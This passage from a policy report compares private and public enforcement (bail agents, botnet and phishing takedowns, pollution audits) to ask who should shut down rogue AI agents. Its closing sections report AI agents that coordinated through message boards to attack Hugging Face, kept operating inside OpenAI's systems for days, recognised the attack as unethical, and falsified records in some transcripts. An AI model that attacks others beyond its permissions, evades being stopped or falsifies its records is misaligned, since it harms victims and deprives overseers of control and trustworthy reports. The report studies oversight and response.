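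Another objection to those powers is that agents can cause harm the study did not measure, such as breaking into the wrong house or injuring a bystander. Other critics object to money bail itself. Harry Blackmun, a Supreme Court justice, called commercial bail "offensive", and Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin had banned it by the time of the study. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, quoted in *Asymmetric Subsidies and the Bail Crisis*, calls money bail "a system that conditions liberty on wealth". Helland and Tabarrok do not claim to settle how to weigh missed trials against the injustice of jailing people who have not been convicted.

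The arrangement also depends on the state collecting forfeited bonds. *Bounty Hunters* (2003), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok, describes how lax regulators and expensive lawyers can make it profitable to write bad bonds. A bond dealer who expects to avoid paying has little reason to pursue defendants who flee.

### Would paying by results work more widely?

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms investigate and prosecute crimes and keep the fines. Their main worry was bribery. If an offender faces a $10,000 fine and the officer who caught him earns the same salary either way, a $2,000 bribe leaves both better off. If the officer keeps the whole fine, the offender can't offer a bribe worth taking. Private enforcers who lost a case would have to pay the accused's legal costs, which should discourage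 weak prosecutions. On these assumptions, payment by results could match or beat a salaried police force.

Landes and Posner (1974) replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that if enforcers keep the fines, the fines serve two conflicting purposes, deterring offenders and paying enforcers. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs very little, so the cheap way to deter an offence is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. But a heavier fine also makes enforcement more lucrative, which draws in more enforcers.

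An invented example has 100 offences a year and investigators who cost $50,000 each. Every extra investigator adds fewer convictions than the last, because investigators solve the easy cases first.

| Investigators | Convictions | Total cost | Revenue at a $5,000 fine | Revenue at a $10,000 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 15 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
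| 3 | 18 | $150,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| 4 | 20 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

At a $5,000 fine, one investigator breaks even and an offender faces an expected fine of $500 (a 10% chance of paying $5,000). The legislature wants an expected fine of about $1,000. A public agency can achieve this at no extra cost by doubling the fine to $10,000 and keeping its one investigator. If enforcement is private, the higher fine makes the work profitable, and investigators keep entering until four of them share the work and the profit is gone. They catch 20 offenders, so the expected fine is $2,000 (a 20% chance of paying $10,000), twice what the legislature wanted, and enforcement costs four times as much.

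The example holds the number of offences at 100. In practice the heavier penalty would deter some people, leaving fewer offenders to catch, and the industry might even shrink. Landes and Posner show that each remaining offender would still be more likely to be caught, because catching one pays more.

The legislature could instead let investigators keep only $5,000 of the $10,000 fine. That brings the number back down to one, but it also brings back bribes, since the investigator and the offender both gain from any payment between $5,000 and $10,000. Becker and Stigler's protection against corruption works only if the enforcer gets the full fine.

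Landes and Posner's second concern seems at least as relevant to AI shutdowns. Legislators cannot draft rules precisely enough to forbid only the conduct they want to stop. A public agency can ignore harmless violations, but a firm paid per violation will pursue any it can prove at a profit. If responders earned a fee for every agent they stopped, they would have a reason to stop harmless agents that had technically exceeded their permissions.

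None of this proves that public enforcement is better. Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency and acknowledge that a real one might do worse. *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, a Harvard Law Review article, discusses how public agencies can also have a financial stake in the penalties they impose. The reply still explains why paying enforcers generously for results can go wrong even if every enforcer is honest.

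### Payment, monitoring and error

Dishonest enforcers can create offences, which is worse than over-enforcing. Garoupa and Klerman (2010), in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, argue that this happens when the reward is larger than the penalty. Under a 1744 law, anyone who handed a beggar to a magistrate earned ten shillings, while the beggar spent a few days in a house of correction. Beggars and their captors arranged arrests and split the money.

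Garoupa and Klerman say that felony rewards caused no such problem, because nobody would agree to be hanged for a share of £40. The McDaniel case suggests that this is too optimistic. The gang did not need its victims to agree, since it could deceive them or lie about them in court. A cap on rewards removes the motive for a staged offence only if the person who takes the blame knows about the plan.

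Landes and Posner expected framing innocent people to be a poor investment for private enforcers, because a true accusation is usually cheaper to prove than a false one. They made an exception for defendants who can't afford a proper defence. Many of the people accused by thief-takers were in that position, at a time when defence lawyers were rare. The rate of wrongful convictions under private enforcement probably depends more on whether the accused can defend themselves effectively than on the enforcers' honesty.

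Bail agents have fewer chances to make this kind of error because a court has named the defendant, set a court date and recorded the failure to appear before anyone starts looking. The agent can still hurt people while pursuing the defendant, but he doesn't decide who counts as a fugitive. At Homestead, by contrast, no neutral party had decided anything before the barges arrived.

Competition between enforcers can also provide some monitoring. For minor offences, England long relied on informers, who typically kept half the fine and so had a reason to take bribes instead. Where anyone could bring a case, some notorious offenders refused to pay bribes because a second informer might prosecute them anyway. Competition didn't discourage bribery when only one informer knew about the offence.

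In the thirteenth century, victims could prosecute crimes privately through a procedure called an appeal. By one estimate, about 40% of these cases ended with the offender paying the victim to drop the charge. Royal judges found a more reliable check when they began sending the dropped cases to a jury anyway. Settlements became less common, but the number of appeals also fell by more than half, because many victims had been prosecuting to get a settlement. Public prosecution became the main way of enforcing the law.

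Commercial bail has survived closer supervision because a court can see for itself whether the defendant has appeared. A firm paid to stop rogue AI agents could show just as easily that an agent was no longer running. It would be harder to establish whether the agent should have been stopped, and the firm's own logs might be the only evidence.

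## What do past takedowns of botnets and websites show?

Companies and governments have both led court-approved takedowns that disabled large criminal networks within days. But criminals often rebuild, and in one 2014 case Microsoft cut off hundreds of lawful addresses for every criminal one. Takedowns resemble AI shutdowns more closely than thief-taking or bail does, because they stop software that depends on other people's machines.

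### Botnets, domains and sinkholes

A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal controls through malicious software, or malware, usually without the owners' knowledge. The criminal might use the botnet to steal passwords, send spam or flood a website with traffic. The infected computers typically get instructions by contacting a command-and-control server.

A domain name, such as example.com, is an address that people and programs can use instead of a computer's numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates domain names into numerical addresses, and an organisation called a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. Criminals often write domain names into their malware so that they can move to a new server without updating every infected machine. This is also a weakness, because whoever controls the domain decides where the infected machines go for instructions.

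Defenders exploit that weakness by redirecting the botnet's traffic to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. The infected computers then connect to the sinkhole instead of the criminal's server. The sinkhole also records their IP addresses so that someone can warn the owners. The malware stays on the computers until someone removes it.

### How Microsoft uses the courts

Microsoft can't order a registry to hand over someone else's domain, so it asks a court to issue the order. It files a civil suit against the people behind the malware, some of whom it may know only by an alias, and argues that they are harming the company and its customers. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports around 40 such cases since 2008.

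The company then asks for an ex parte order, which a judge can grant before the defendants know about the case. The usual reason is that criminals would move their operation if warned. If granted, the order directs the registries to transfer the domains or point them at Microsoft's servers, which act as the sinkhole. Microsoft passes details of the infections to internet providers and national emergency response teams. The providers can then identify and contact customers with infected machines.

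This procedure puts a judge between the enforcer and the target, a safeguard that was missing at Homestead. But the judge usually hears only Microsoft's account. Criminals have good reason to stay away from court, so the company's evidence may go unchallenged even after the takedown.

### The No-IP failure

In June 2014, Microsoft used this method against a legitimate business. No-IP, a service of the Nevada company Vitalwerks, offered dynamic DNS, which keeps a fixed web address pointing to a computer whose numerical address changes. Customers used it for home security cameras and small servers, among other things, but criminals also used it to control computers infected with two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

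On June 19, Microsoft sued two foreign nationals and Vitalwerks, the company that ran No-IP, and a federal court in Nevada granted Microsoft an ex parte order a week later. When Microsoft announced the case, its lawyer Boscovich wrote that No-IP had not done enough about repeated reports of abuse. *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (Ullrich, 2014) recorded No-IP's complaint that Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious addresses.

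The order gave Microsoft control of DNS for 23 No-IP domains. Each domain had many subdomains (hostnames) belonging to separate customers. Microsoft planned to send about 18,000 malicious hostnames to its sinkhole and let the rest work normally, but its servers could not handle all the requests. According to No-IP (2014), nearly 5 million hostnames belonging to 1.8 million innocent customers went offline. One customer could no longer use his cameras to check on his ageing father.

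No-IP had an interest in emphasising the damage, and Microsoft acknowledged only that "a number of" customers had suffered outages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepted the figure of about 5 million and called the order 99.6% overbroad, since 18,000 is about 0.4% of 5 million.

Microsoft began returning the domains after two days. On July 9 the companies announced a settlement with confidential terms, according to The Register (2014). Microsoft dropped the case, blamed a technical error and accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part. Vitalwerks agreed to disable the malicious subdomains permanently.

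The settlement announcement also credited Vitalwerks with taking "immediate corrective action" once Microsoft showed it the evidence. The original secrecy therefore looks unnecessary, since Microsoft might have got the 18,000 hostnames disabled by asking, without touching the others. EFF accepted that Microsoft may have had reason to surprise the botnet operators but saw none for surprising No-IP, which could have told the judge how many lawful customers the order would affect. Microsoft's court papers had left open whether other subdomains existed, referring to them with the words "if there are any such sub-domains at all".

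EFF also argued that the order was legally defective because the federal rule Microsoft relied on lets an ex parte order bind only the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and the registries were none of these. In *Takedowns*, a review of several cases, the security practitioner Bambenek faulted Microsoft for taking over infrastructure it couldn't manage, apparently without assessing the risk to bystanders. The judge's approval did little to prevent this, because the plan sounded narrow and nobody in court was able to question whether Microsoft could carry it out.

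### Lumma Stealer and the joint operations of 2026

Lumma Stealer was malware that stole passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency. Its Russia-based developer sold it to other criminals by subscription. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that the company found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over two months. It sued in a federal court in Georgia on May 13, 2025, and used the resulting order to seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains. Microsoft said it would redirect traffic from more than 1,300 of these domains to its own servers, including 300 domains that law enforcement had acted on with Europol's support.

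The US Justice Department separately obtained warrants for five domains where Lumma's customers logged in. It seized two on May 19. The next day, the operators told their customers about three replacements, and the government seized those a day later. Europol and Japan's cybercrime centre helped suspend local infrastructure.

Neither Microsoft nor the department reported cutting off lawful users. Public involvement may have helped, but the department described Microsoft's suit as independent, so officials may not have checked the company's list. The choice of target probably mattered more, because criminals had set up Lumma's domains for their own use, while No-IP's domains served mostly ordinary customers.

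Microsoft continued to work with public authorities in 2026. In January, it sued the crime service RedVDS in the UK, its first civil action outside the United States, because a British provider hosted the service's infrastructure (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*). In March, it coordinated with a Europol programme to seize 330 domains behind Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit that could bypass multifactor authentication (Microsoft, 2026). In October, it worked with Japan's National Police Agency on a court order against three phishing platforms (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*).

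The June case was legally more ambitious. Different criminals had developed Amadey, which gains access to computers, and StealC, which steals passwords from them, but both programs relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft treated both groups as a single conspiracy under RICO, a US law against organised crime, and disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes what was probably the government side of the same operation, in which authorities in several countries disabled 326 servers and 142 domains. Treating people who share infrastructure as one conspiracy lets a single court order reach much further. This is efficient if everyone using the servers is a criminal, but could repeat the No-IP mistake if some are not.

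Companies can also do technical work while officials supply the legal powers. Sality was a peer-to-peer botnet, meaning its infected computers passed commands to one another. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, from September 2026, describes how the security firm CrowdStrike carried out the sinkhole operation while authorities in the United States and three European countries acted against the domains. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation took on the job of helping internet providers find and notify victims.

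Most of these figures come from the companies and agencies involved. The figures mainly count seized domains and disconnected machines, and don't measure how much crime a takedown prevented or for how long. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes the effects of earlier police takedowns of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, including a takedown in 2018, as short-lived.

### The Conficker volunteers

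The Conficker Working Group relied mainly on voluntary cooperation by domain registries rather than on court orders. Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Early versions generated 250 seemingly random domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed only one of those domains to send instructions, so the defenders had to block them all.

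Researchers worked out the formula and could then predict each day's domain names. Microsoft, security firms, academics and registries arranged to register or block the names before the author could use them. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 countries' domains, and the group had less than three weeks to prepare.

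The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the volunteers blocked most of these names. But they missed two or three in March 2009, which allowed some infected machines to update. Nearly a million computers moved to the new version.

Rendon interviewed 15 members of the group, who then commented on the draft, so the review is partly a self-assessment. All but one considered the effort at least a qualified success in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. However, the worm creator's intentions remain unclear, and nobody knows whether a major attack would have happened without the effort.

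The members were much more critical of the effort to clean up infected computers, which some called an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still carrying the worm, and nobody had identified its author. Many members had full-time jobs elsewhere, so they struggled to double-check lists or hold anyone responsible for mistakes. The members recommended a small paid staff. Several said that information flowed to the US government but not back.

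The group also shut down a few legitimate websites, though Rendon considered the error rate surprisingly low. It restored the sites promptly after their owners complained, but the owners had to complain to the same people who had taken the sites down. Rendon acknowledges that some might question the group's authority to act without regulatory oversight, but defends the takedowns as essential. Some analysts say that authorities in China took over domains that already had owners without investigating them first.

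Private practice seems to have remained uneven. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) judged in *Beheading Hydras* that companies' methods for taking down botnets were well-intentioned but mostly ad hoc.

### Coreflood and the government's stop command

In April 2011, the US government redirected the Coreflood botnet and also told infected machines to stop running the malware. Coreflood recorded what people typed and helped criminals empty victims' bank accounts. Prosecutors sued 13 unnamed defendants and obtained permission to seize 29 domains, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported. They also obtained a temporary restraining order that allowed a substitute server to answer the infected computers with a stop command.

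The order limited what the government could do with the machines. In the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), prosecutors told the court that the server responded only to computers in the United States, as the order required, and received no content from them. The government had to keep sending the command because Coreflood tried to run again whenever a computer restarted. It planned to uninstall the malware only for owners who consented in writing. The court then issued an injunction to continue the arrangement, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

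Within ten days, daily signals from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, where nobody was sending the stop command. Other measures therefore probably caused most of the decline. Seizing the servers stopped Coreflood from updating itself, so antivirus companies could catch up, and the FBI was notifying victims. The signals are only a rough guide to the number of infected computers, because one computer could send several a day.

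The stop command also helped a hospital network that found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. The malware had already stopped stealing data, so the network could concentrate on repairs.

Critics of the Coreflood takedown worried at the time about its method and the precedent it set. In iTnews' *Coreflood takedown may lead to trouble*, Chris Palmer of EFF warns that the criminals could have changed the malware to delete files when it received a stop command. HD Moore, a security researcher, asks what would prevent the FBI from using the technique against political speech. Gary Warner of the University of Alabama at Birmingham replies that experts had tested the procedure thoroughly. The operation caused no reported damage, which supports Warner on the immediate risk but doesn't address Moore's concern about later uses.

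### Removing malware under warrant

The FBI later began deleting malware from private machines without asking the owners. A 2016 change to Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, made this easier. According to Lawfare, one judge can now approve a warrant covering infected computers in many districts. Prosecutors previously needed a separate warrant in each district.

In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to remove malicious code from Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners had not installed a security update. CyberScoop reported a similar operation in 2022 against a botnet belonging to Sandworm, a Russian hacking group. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the Justice Department used nine warrants to delete the PlugX malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks, and told the owners afterwards through their internet providers. The Stack reported that the FBI delayed the notice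 because early publicity could have let the hackers change the malware and do more damage.

An operation in April 2026 left owners with more control. Russian military intelligence had altered the settings on home and small-office routers to intercept passwords. The FBI sent the routers commands that restored safe settings and blocked the route the hackers had used. According to the Justice Department, agents tested the commands extensively on the affected models and collected no content from lawful users. Owners could reverse the changes by pressing the reset button. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November, federal authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers.

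The government seems to have taken several of these precautions voluntarily. A judge considering a warrant mainly asks whether there is probable cause to believe that the property is connected to a crime, and whether the warrant describes it specifically enough. Edgar (2024) argues in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that this is too weak a check on what he calls mass hacking. In a case against a Chinese botnet, the judge did not have to consider whether the operation would work or what would happen if it went wrong. Prosecutors could also delay notifying the device owners for up to 60 days.

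Edgar thinks the operations were beneficial but worries that officials could use the same legal theory to delete any code they consider criminal, such as encryption software if Congress effectively outlawed it. He proposes a law that would limit remote removal to hijacked devices, forbid copying other data and protect the devices' legitimate functions. Courts could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit each operation and report any mistakes. The judge in the No-IP case lacked such advice on capacity and side effects, so private applicants should probably face the same review.

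### How often do takedowns hit the wrong target?

| Takedown | Leader | Authority | Reported effect on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Volunteer group | Mainly registries' cooperation | A few websites wrongly shut, then restored |
| Coreflood, 2011 | US government | Civil court orders and warrants | No damage reported |
| No-IP, 2014 | Microsoft | Ex parte order | Nearly 5 million hostnames offline |
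| Lumma, 2025 | Microsoft and US government | Civil court order and warrants | None reported |
| Hijacked routers, 2026 | FBI | Court authorisation | None, according to the government |

The absence of reported harm doesn't show how often these takedowns were mistaken. The organisations that carried them out also supplied most of the information about them, and someone whose website briefly disappears may never learn why. Copyright enforcement provides better data on mistakes because private companies send enormous numbers of takedown requests and researchers can inspect many of them.

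Under US copyright law, a rights holder can ask an online service to remove infringing material without going to court. A service that responds promptly is protected from liability, so it has a reason to comply even if the request looks doubtful. Commercial firms that remove phishing sites also depend heavily on private notices.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests that recipients had shared with Lumen, a public archive. The sample came from more than 108 million requests made over six months in 2013, almost all to Google Web Search. Reviewers compared each request with the material it targeted. In 4.2% of cases, the material did not match the copyrighted work in the request, which would mean about 4.5 million mismatched requests if that rate held across the whole set. The study also found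 that 28.4% of requests raised clear questions about their validity, such as whether the use might be lawful.

Such questions were much more common in a separate sample of requests to Google Image Search, where about 70% raised them. One person had sent more than half of the requests in this sample. Excluding that person's requests, the figure was still more than a third.

The first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) recorded more than 722 million claims in six months through Content ID, YouTube's automatic matching system. Users disputed about 0.5% of the claims and won 60% of those disputes, or roughly 2.2 million. Mistaken claims may be more common than the dispute rate suggests, because many users with a good case may never have complained.

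Both sets of figures show how errors accumulate when software makes accusations easy to generate, no independent party checks them first, and the recipient takes a legal risk by refusing. Neither set predicts how often a responder would shut down the wrong AI agent, but a law that protected hosts from liability only if they promptly shut down any agent named in a complaint would create similar incentives.

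### What carries over to AI agents

In September 2026, Microsoft took down EvilTokens, an AI-enabled crime service that automated the analysis of compromised mailboxes in preparation for fraud. CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* reports that Microsoft seized websites and disabled domains, much as it had in earlier cases. Criminals were running the service, so the case shows that this method can work against people who misuse AI, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would work against an agent that has escaped its operator's control.

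A typical agent depends on a remote service even more than a botnet does, because it must repeatedly call the developer's model to decide what to do. Cutting off the account it uses stops its reasoning, whereas a sinkhole leaves a botnet's malware on the victim's computer. A takedown could therefore be more complete for an agent than for a botnet, if the developer can identify the account and the agent has no other model to use.

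The No-IP case shows the risk of targeting a whole model, which, like each No-IP domain, has many lawful users. An individual account is more like a single hostname. Before approving an order against a model, a judge would need to know whether the developer could isolate the account in question and, if not, how many other people would lose service.

It is harder to stop an agent from restarting elsewhere. Lumma's operators set up three replacement domains within a day, and the government needed another day to seize them. An agent with credentials for several hosts might move faster. Defenders could list Conficker's future domains because the worm generated them with a formula, but they can't calculate an agent's next location that way. An order that named only one machine or account could soon be useless, while one that covered every future location would give the enforcer broad discretion.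 A possible compromise is to let the enforcer follow the agent to new accounts for a short time, then require the enforcer to justify each addition to the judge.

Seizing a domain could still disrupt agents that coordinate through a website, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. But the agents might continue their tasks separately or find another place to exchange messages. Stop commands would also be less reliable than they were with Coreflood. The FBI could test its commands against known malware and router models, but an agent may respond differently to the same message on different occasions. Stopping the model or machine that runs the agent doesn't depend on how the agent responds.

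Malware such as Coreflood had no lawful function, so a judge didn't have to worry about depriving anyone of it. An AI agent may be doing useful work for a paying customer while also breaking into someone else's system. Deciding whether to stop it could require evidence about its permissions and the customer's instructions, which makes mistakes more likely.

The deployer can often supply that evidence. Unlike a botnet's operator, it is usually an identifiable customer and may want the agent stopped as much as the victim does. The usual argument for an ex parte order is therefore weaker, unless the deployer seems complicit or delay would be dangerous. When warning the deployer, the enforcer should still avoid using an inbox that the agent can read.

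## What happens when the enforcer is paid by a client?

An enforcer paid by a client tends to work quickly for that client and do little for anybody else. This suits a bank that wants a fake copy of its website removed, but it works badly when the enforcer has to report on its own client, because it can lose the next contract by reporting honestly. The best measurements of both effects come from studies outside AI, of phishing websites and of pollution audits in India.

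### Takedown companies that kept their lists to themselves

Phishing sites imitate a bank or shop to steal customers' passwords. Banks hire takedown companies to find these sites and persuade whoever hosts them to remove them. In 2008 the takedown companies believed they got sites removed within hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, computer scientists at Cambridge, repeatedly measured averages of several days.

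To find out why, Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, combined six months of phishing reports from several sources, including two rival takedown companies. They monitored every site until it disappeared, whoever had reported it, so they could see which sites the company with the contract had missed.

The two companies did not share their lists with each other. If company B found a fake site for a bank that had hired company A, B left it alone and A might never learn of it. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton's summary of the results on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a site lasted about five days longer if the contracted company never learned of it, and about two days longer if it learned late.

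The gap was wider still for one of A's biggest clients, a bank. Clayton's conference slides, *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (2008), report that A was unaware of about half of the roughly 2,400 sites imitating this bank. Those sites lasted 254 hours on average, against 21 hours for the sites that only A knew about. Some of this difference may not be due to A's efforts, because others have less time to notice a site that vanishes quickly.

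Sharing would have helped A's clients far more than B's. Clayton roughly estimates that it would have cut the potential six-month losses of A's banks from $276 million to $113 million, but those of B's banks only from $32 million to $28.5 million. B had a fuller list, or perhaps just smaller clients that criminals attacked less often. Either way, B had little to gain from sharing and would have given up a selling point.

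Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on Clayton's post that compulsory sharing would make protection worse. He argued that detection is expensive and that the best companies would leave the business if they had to hand their results to weaker competitors. Moore and Clayton pointed to antivirus companies, which had shared samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s and still competed. They hoped that the banks, as the paying customers, would insist on sharing. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that Moore tried to persuade the takedown companies himself and failed.

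One gang's sites provided a more direct test of how payment affects removal. Each of its domains imitated many banks, so removing a domain protected all of those banks. Both companies tracked these domains but tried to remove them only once one of their own clients was a target. In late 2007, domains launched while neither company had a client under attack lasted 141 hours on average, compared with 41 to 48 hours when at least one did. Many of the days with no client under attack fell in December, so holidays may explain part of the difference.

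The delays matter because people keep falling victim to old phishing sites. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) reported that criminals were still sending new spam to advertise 75% of the sites that had survived for a week. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains still stayed accessible for an average of 11.5 days after detection.

### Removal speed depends on who wants the site gone

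*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long different kinds of illegal website survived.

| Type of site | Who pursued removal | Sites | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4 hours | 0 hours |
| Phishing on free web hosting, unknown to the company | Unclear | 155 | 115 hours | 29 hours |
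| Fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money safely | Volunteers | 696 | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Recruitment of "mules" to move stolen money | Mostly volunteers | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Online pharmacies on hijacked computers | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

A median of zero means at least half of the sites were gone before the researchers first checked them. The technology mattered less than who was complaining. The pharmacies used "fast-flux" hosting, which keeps moving a site between hijacked computers, and phishing sites on the same kind of hosting lasted only 96 hours. Moore and Clayton attribute the difference to the banks' motivation, though domain registrars may also recognise a fake bank as a crime more easily.

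Banks ignored the mule-recruitment sites even though phishing gangs needed mules to collect their money. No bank could be sure that removing such a site would help it more than its competitors. In October 2007, criminals recruited mules under the name of a real business, the Draper Investment Company, and all seven sites were gone within 62 hours. Eight days later the same design reappeared under the name of an invented company, Cronos. With no real business to complain, those sites lasted 214 hours on average.

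The figures for child abuse images suggest that public enforcement would not necessarily do better. These images stayed up for a month on average, although they are illegal almost everywhere and no client had to pay for their removal. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, expected hosts in Britain to remove them within 48 hours. When the host was abroad, the foundation notified that country's police and sometimes a local hotline, then took no further action. It told Moore and Clayton that contacting foreign hosts directly would be "treading on other people's toes". Banks and volunteers wrote directly to the host, wherever it was. Police may also prefer to gather evidence before a site disappears.

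A rogue agent that moves between countries could expose the same weakness. A company whose systems are under attack will contact any host that might help, while a national agency may have to pass the case to a foreign counterpart and wait.

### Auditors who worked for the polluter

The conflict of interest is worse when a company pays someone to report on the company itself than when a client hires a takedown company, which at least wants the same thing as the client.

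In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

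*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an alternative that the researchers tested with the regulator. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

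Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The problem was much worse for some pollutants. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research centre that ran the trial, reports that auditors recorded 7% of plants as breaking the particulate limit when 59% were.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

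Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. In response to the results, the regulator required random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Accurate reports probably changed the plants' behaviour only because the regulator could respond by closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity. Almost 10% of plants had lost their utilities for some period in the year before the trial.

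### Developers and hired responders

A bank loses money for as long as a phishing site stays up, so it has a strong incentive to get the site taken down. A developer has less incentive to stop its agent from attacking somebody else, because the victim bears most of the immediate harm and the developer bears the cost of stopping it. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity adds to the developer's incentive but may not make it as strong as the bank's, especially if the developer thinks nobody will trace the agent.

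The July 2026 attack didn't test this conflict, since OpenAI's main model had no customers. The conflict would be more serious for a model that thousands of businesses pay to use.

Responders hired by the victim have the opposite incentive. They will want the agent out quickly, but their job may end once the client is safe. Hugging Face's staff were in much the same position when they expelled OpenAI's agents, which carried on inside OpenAI for another six days. A hired responder might also find evidence of other victims but have no contract that covers warning them.

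A responder working for the developer or deployer has more to hide for the client. Companies often hire incident responders through their lawyers, partly hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. This may encourage the client to speak frankly, and the lawyers may have good reasons to check a report before release. But it also means that whoever decides whether to warn outsiders is paid to limit the client's liability. In the Brown University example, where a firm's agent breaks into hospitals and utilities, a responder hired by the firm might be the first to learn which hospitals are affected.

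Evaluators who test models for developers can end up investigating a customer, and sometimes themselves. For example, a configuration error by Irregular gave models internet access. If Irregular had reviewed the incident, it would have had to judge its own mistake as well as the developers' supervision.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. Two of the investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no fee from OpenAI, although Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators depended on OpenAI mainly for evidence, which outside funding could not have provided.

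They were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after their drafts noted questions and gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to obstruct the inquiry.

The limits on scope did more damage. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package service on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. This left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training and the days after July 13 when they were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes, and whether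 agents had used the board to attack anyone else. The investigators could explain in detail how the agents organised the attack, but they had no mandate to ask why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also suggested changes, and the investigators adjusted some of the emphasis and tone in response. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the text did not acknowledge, and they wrote that it had not.

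The obvious objection to this arrangement is that investigators who hope to be invited back will go easy on the company. The investigators partly concede this in a footnote, which says that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that they worried their report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

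The published findings are unflattering. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was unethical, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified. Concern for the client relationship therefore probably influenced the wording more than the main findings, though outsiders can't confirm this without the private version.

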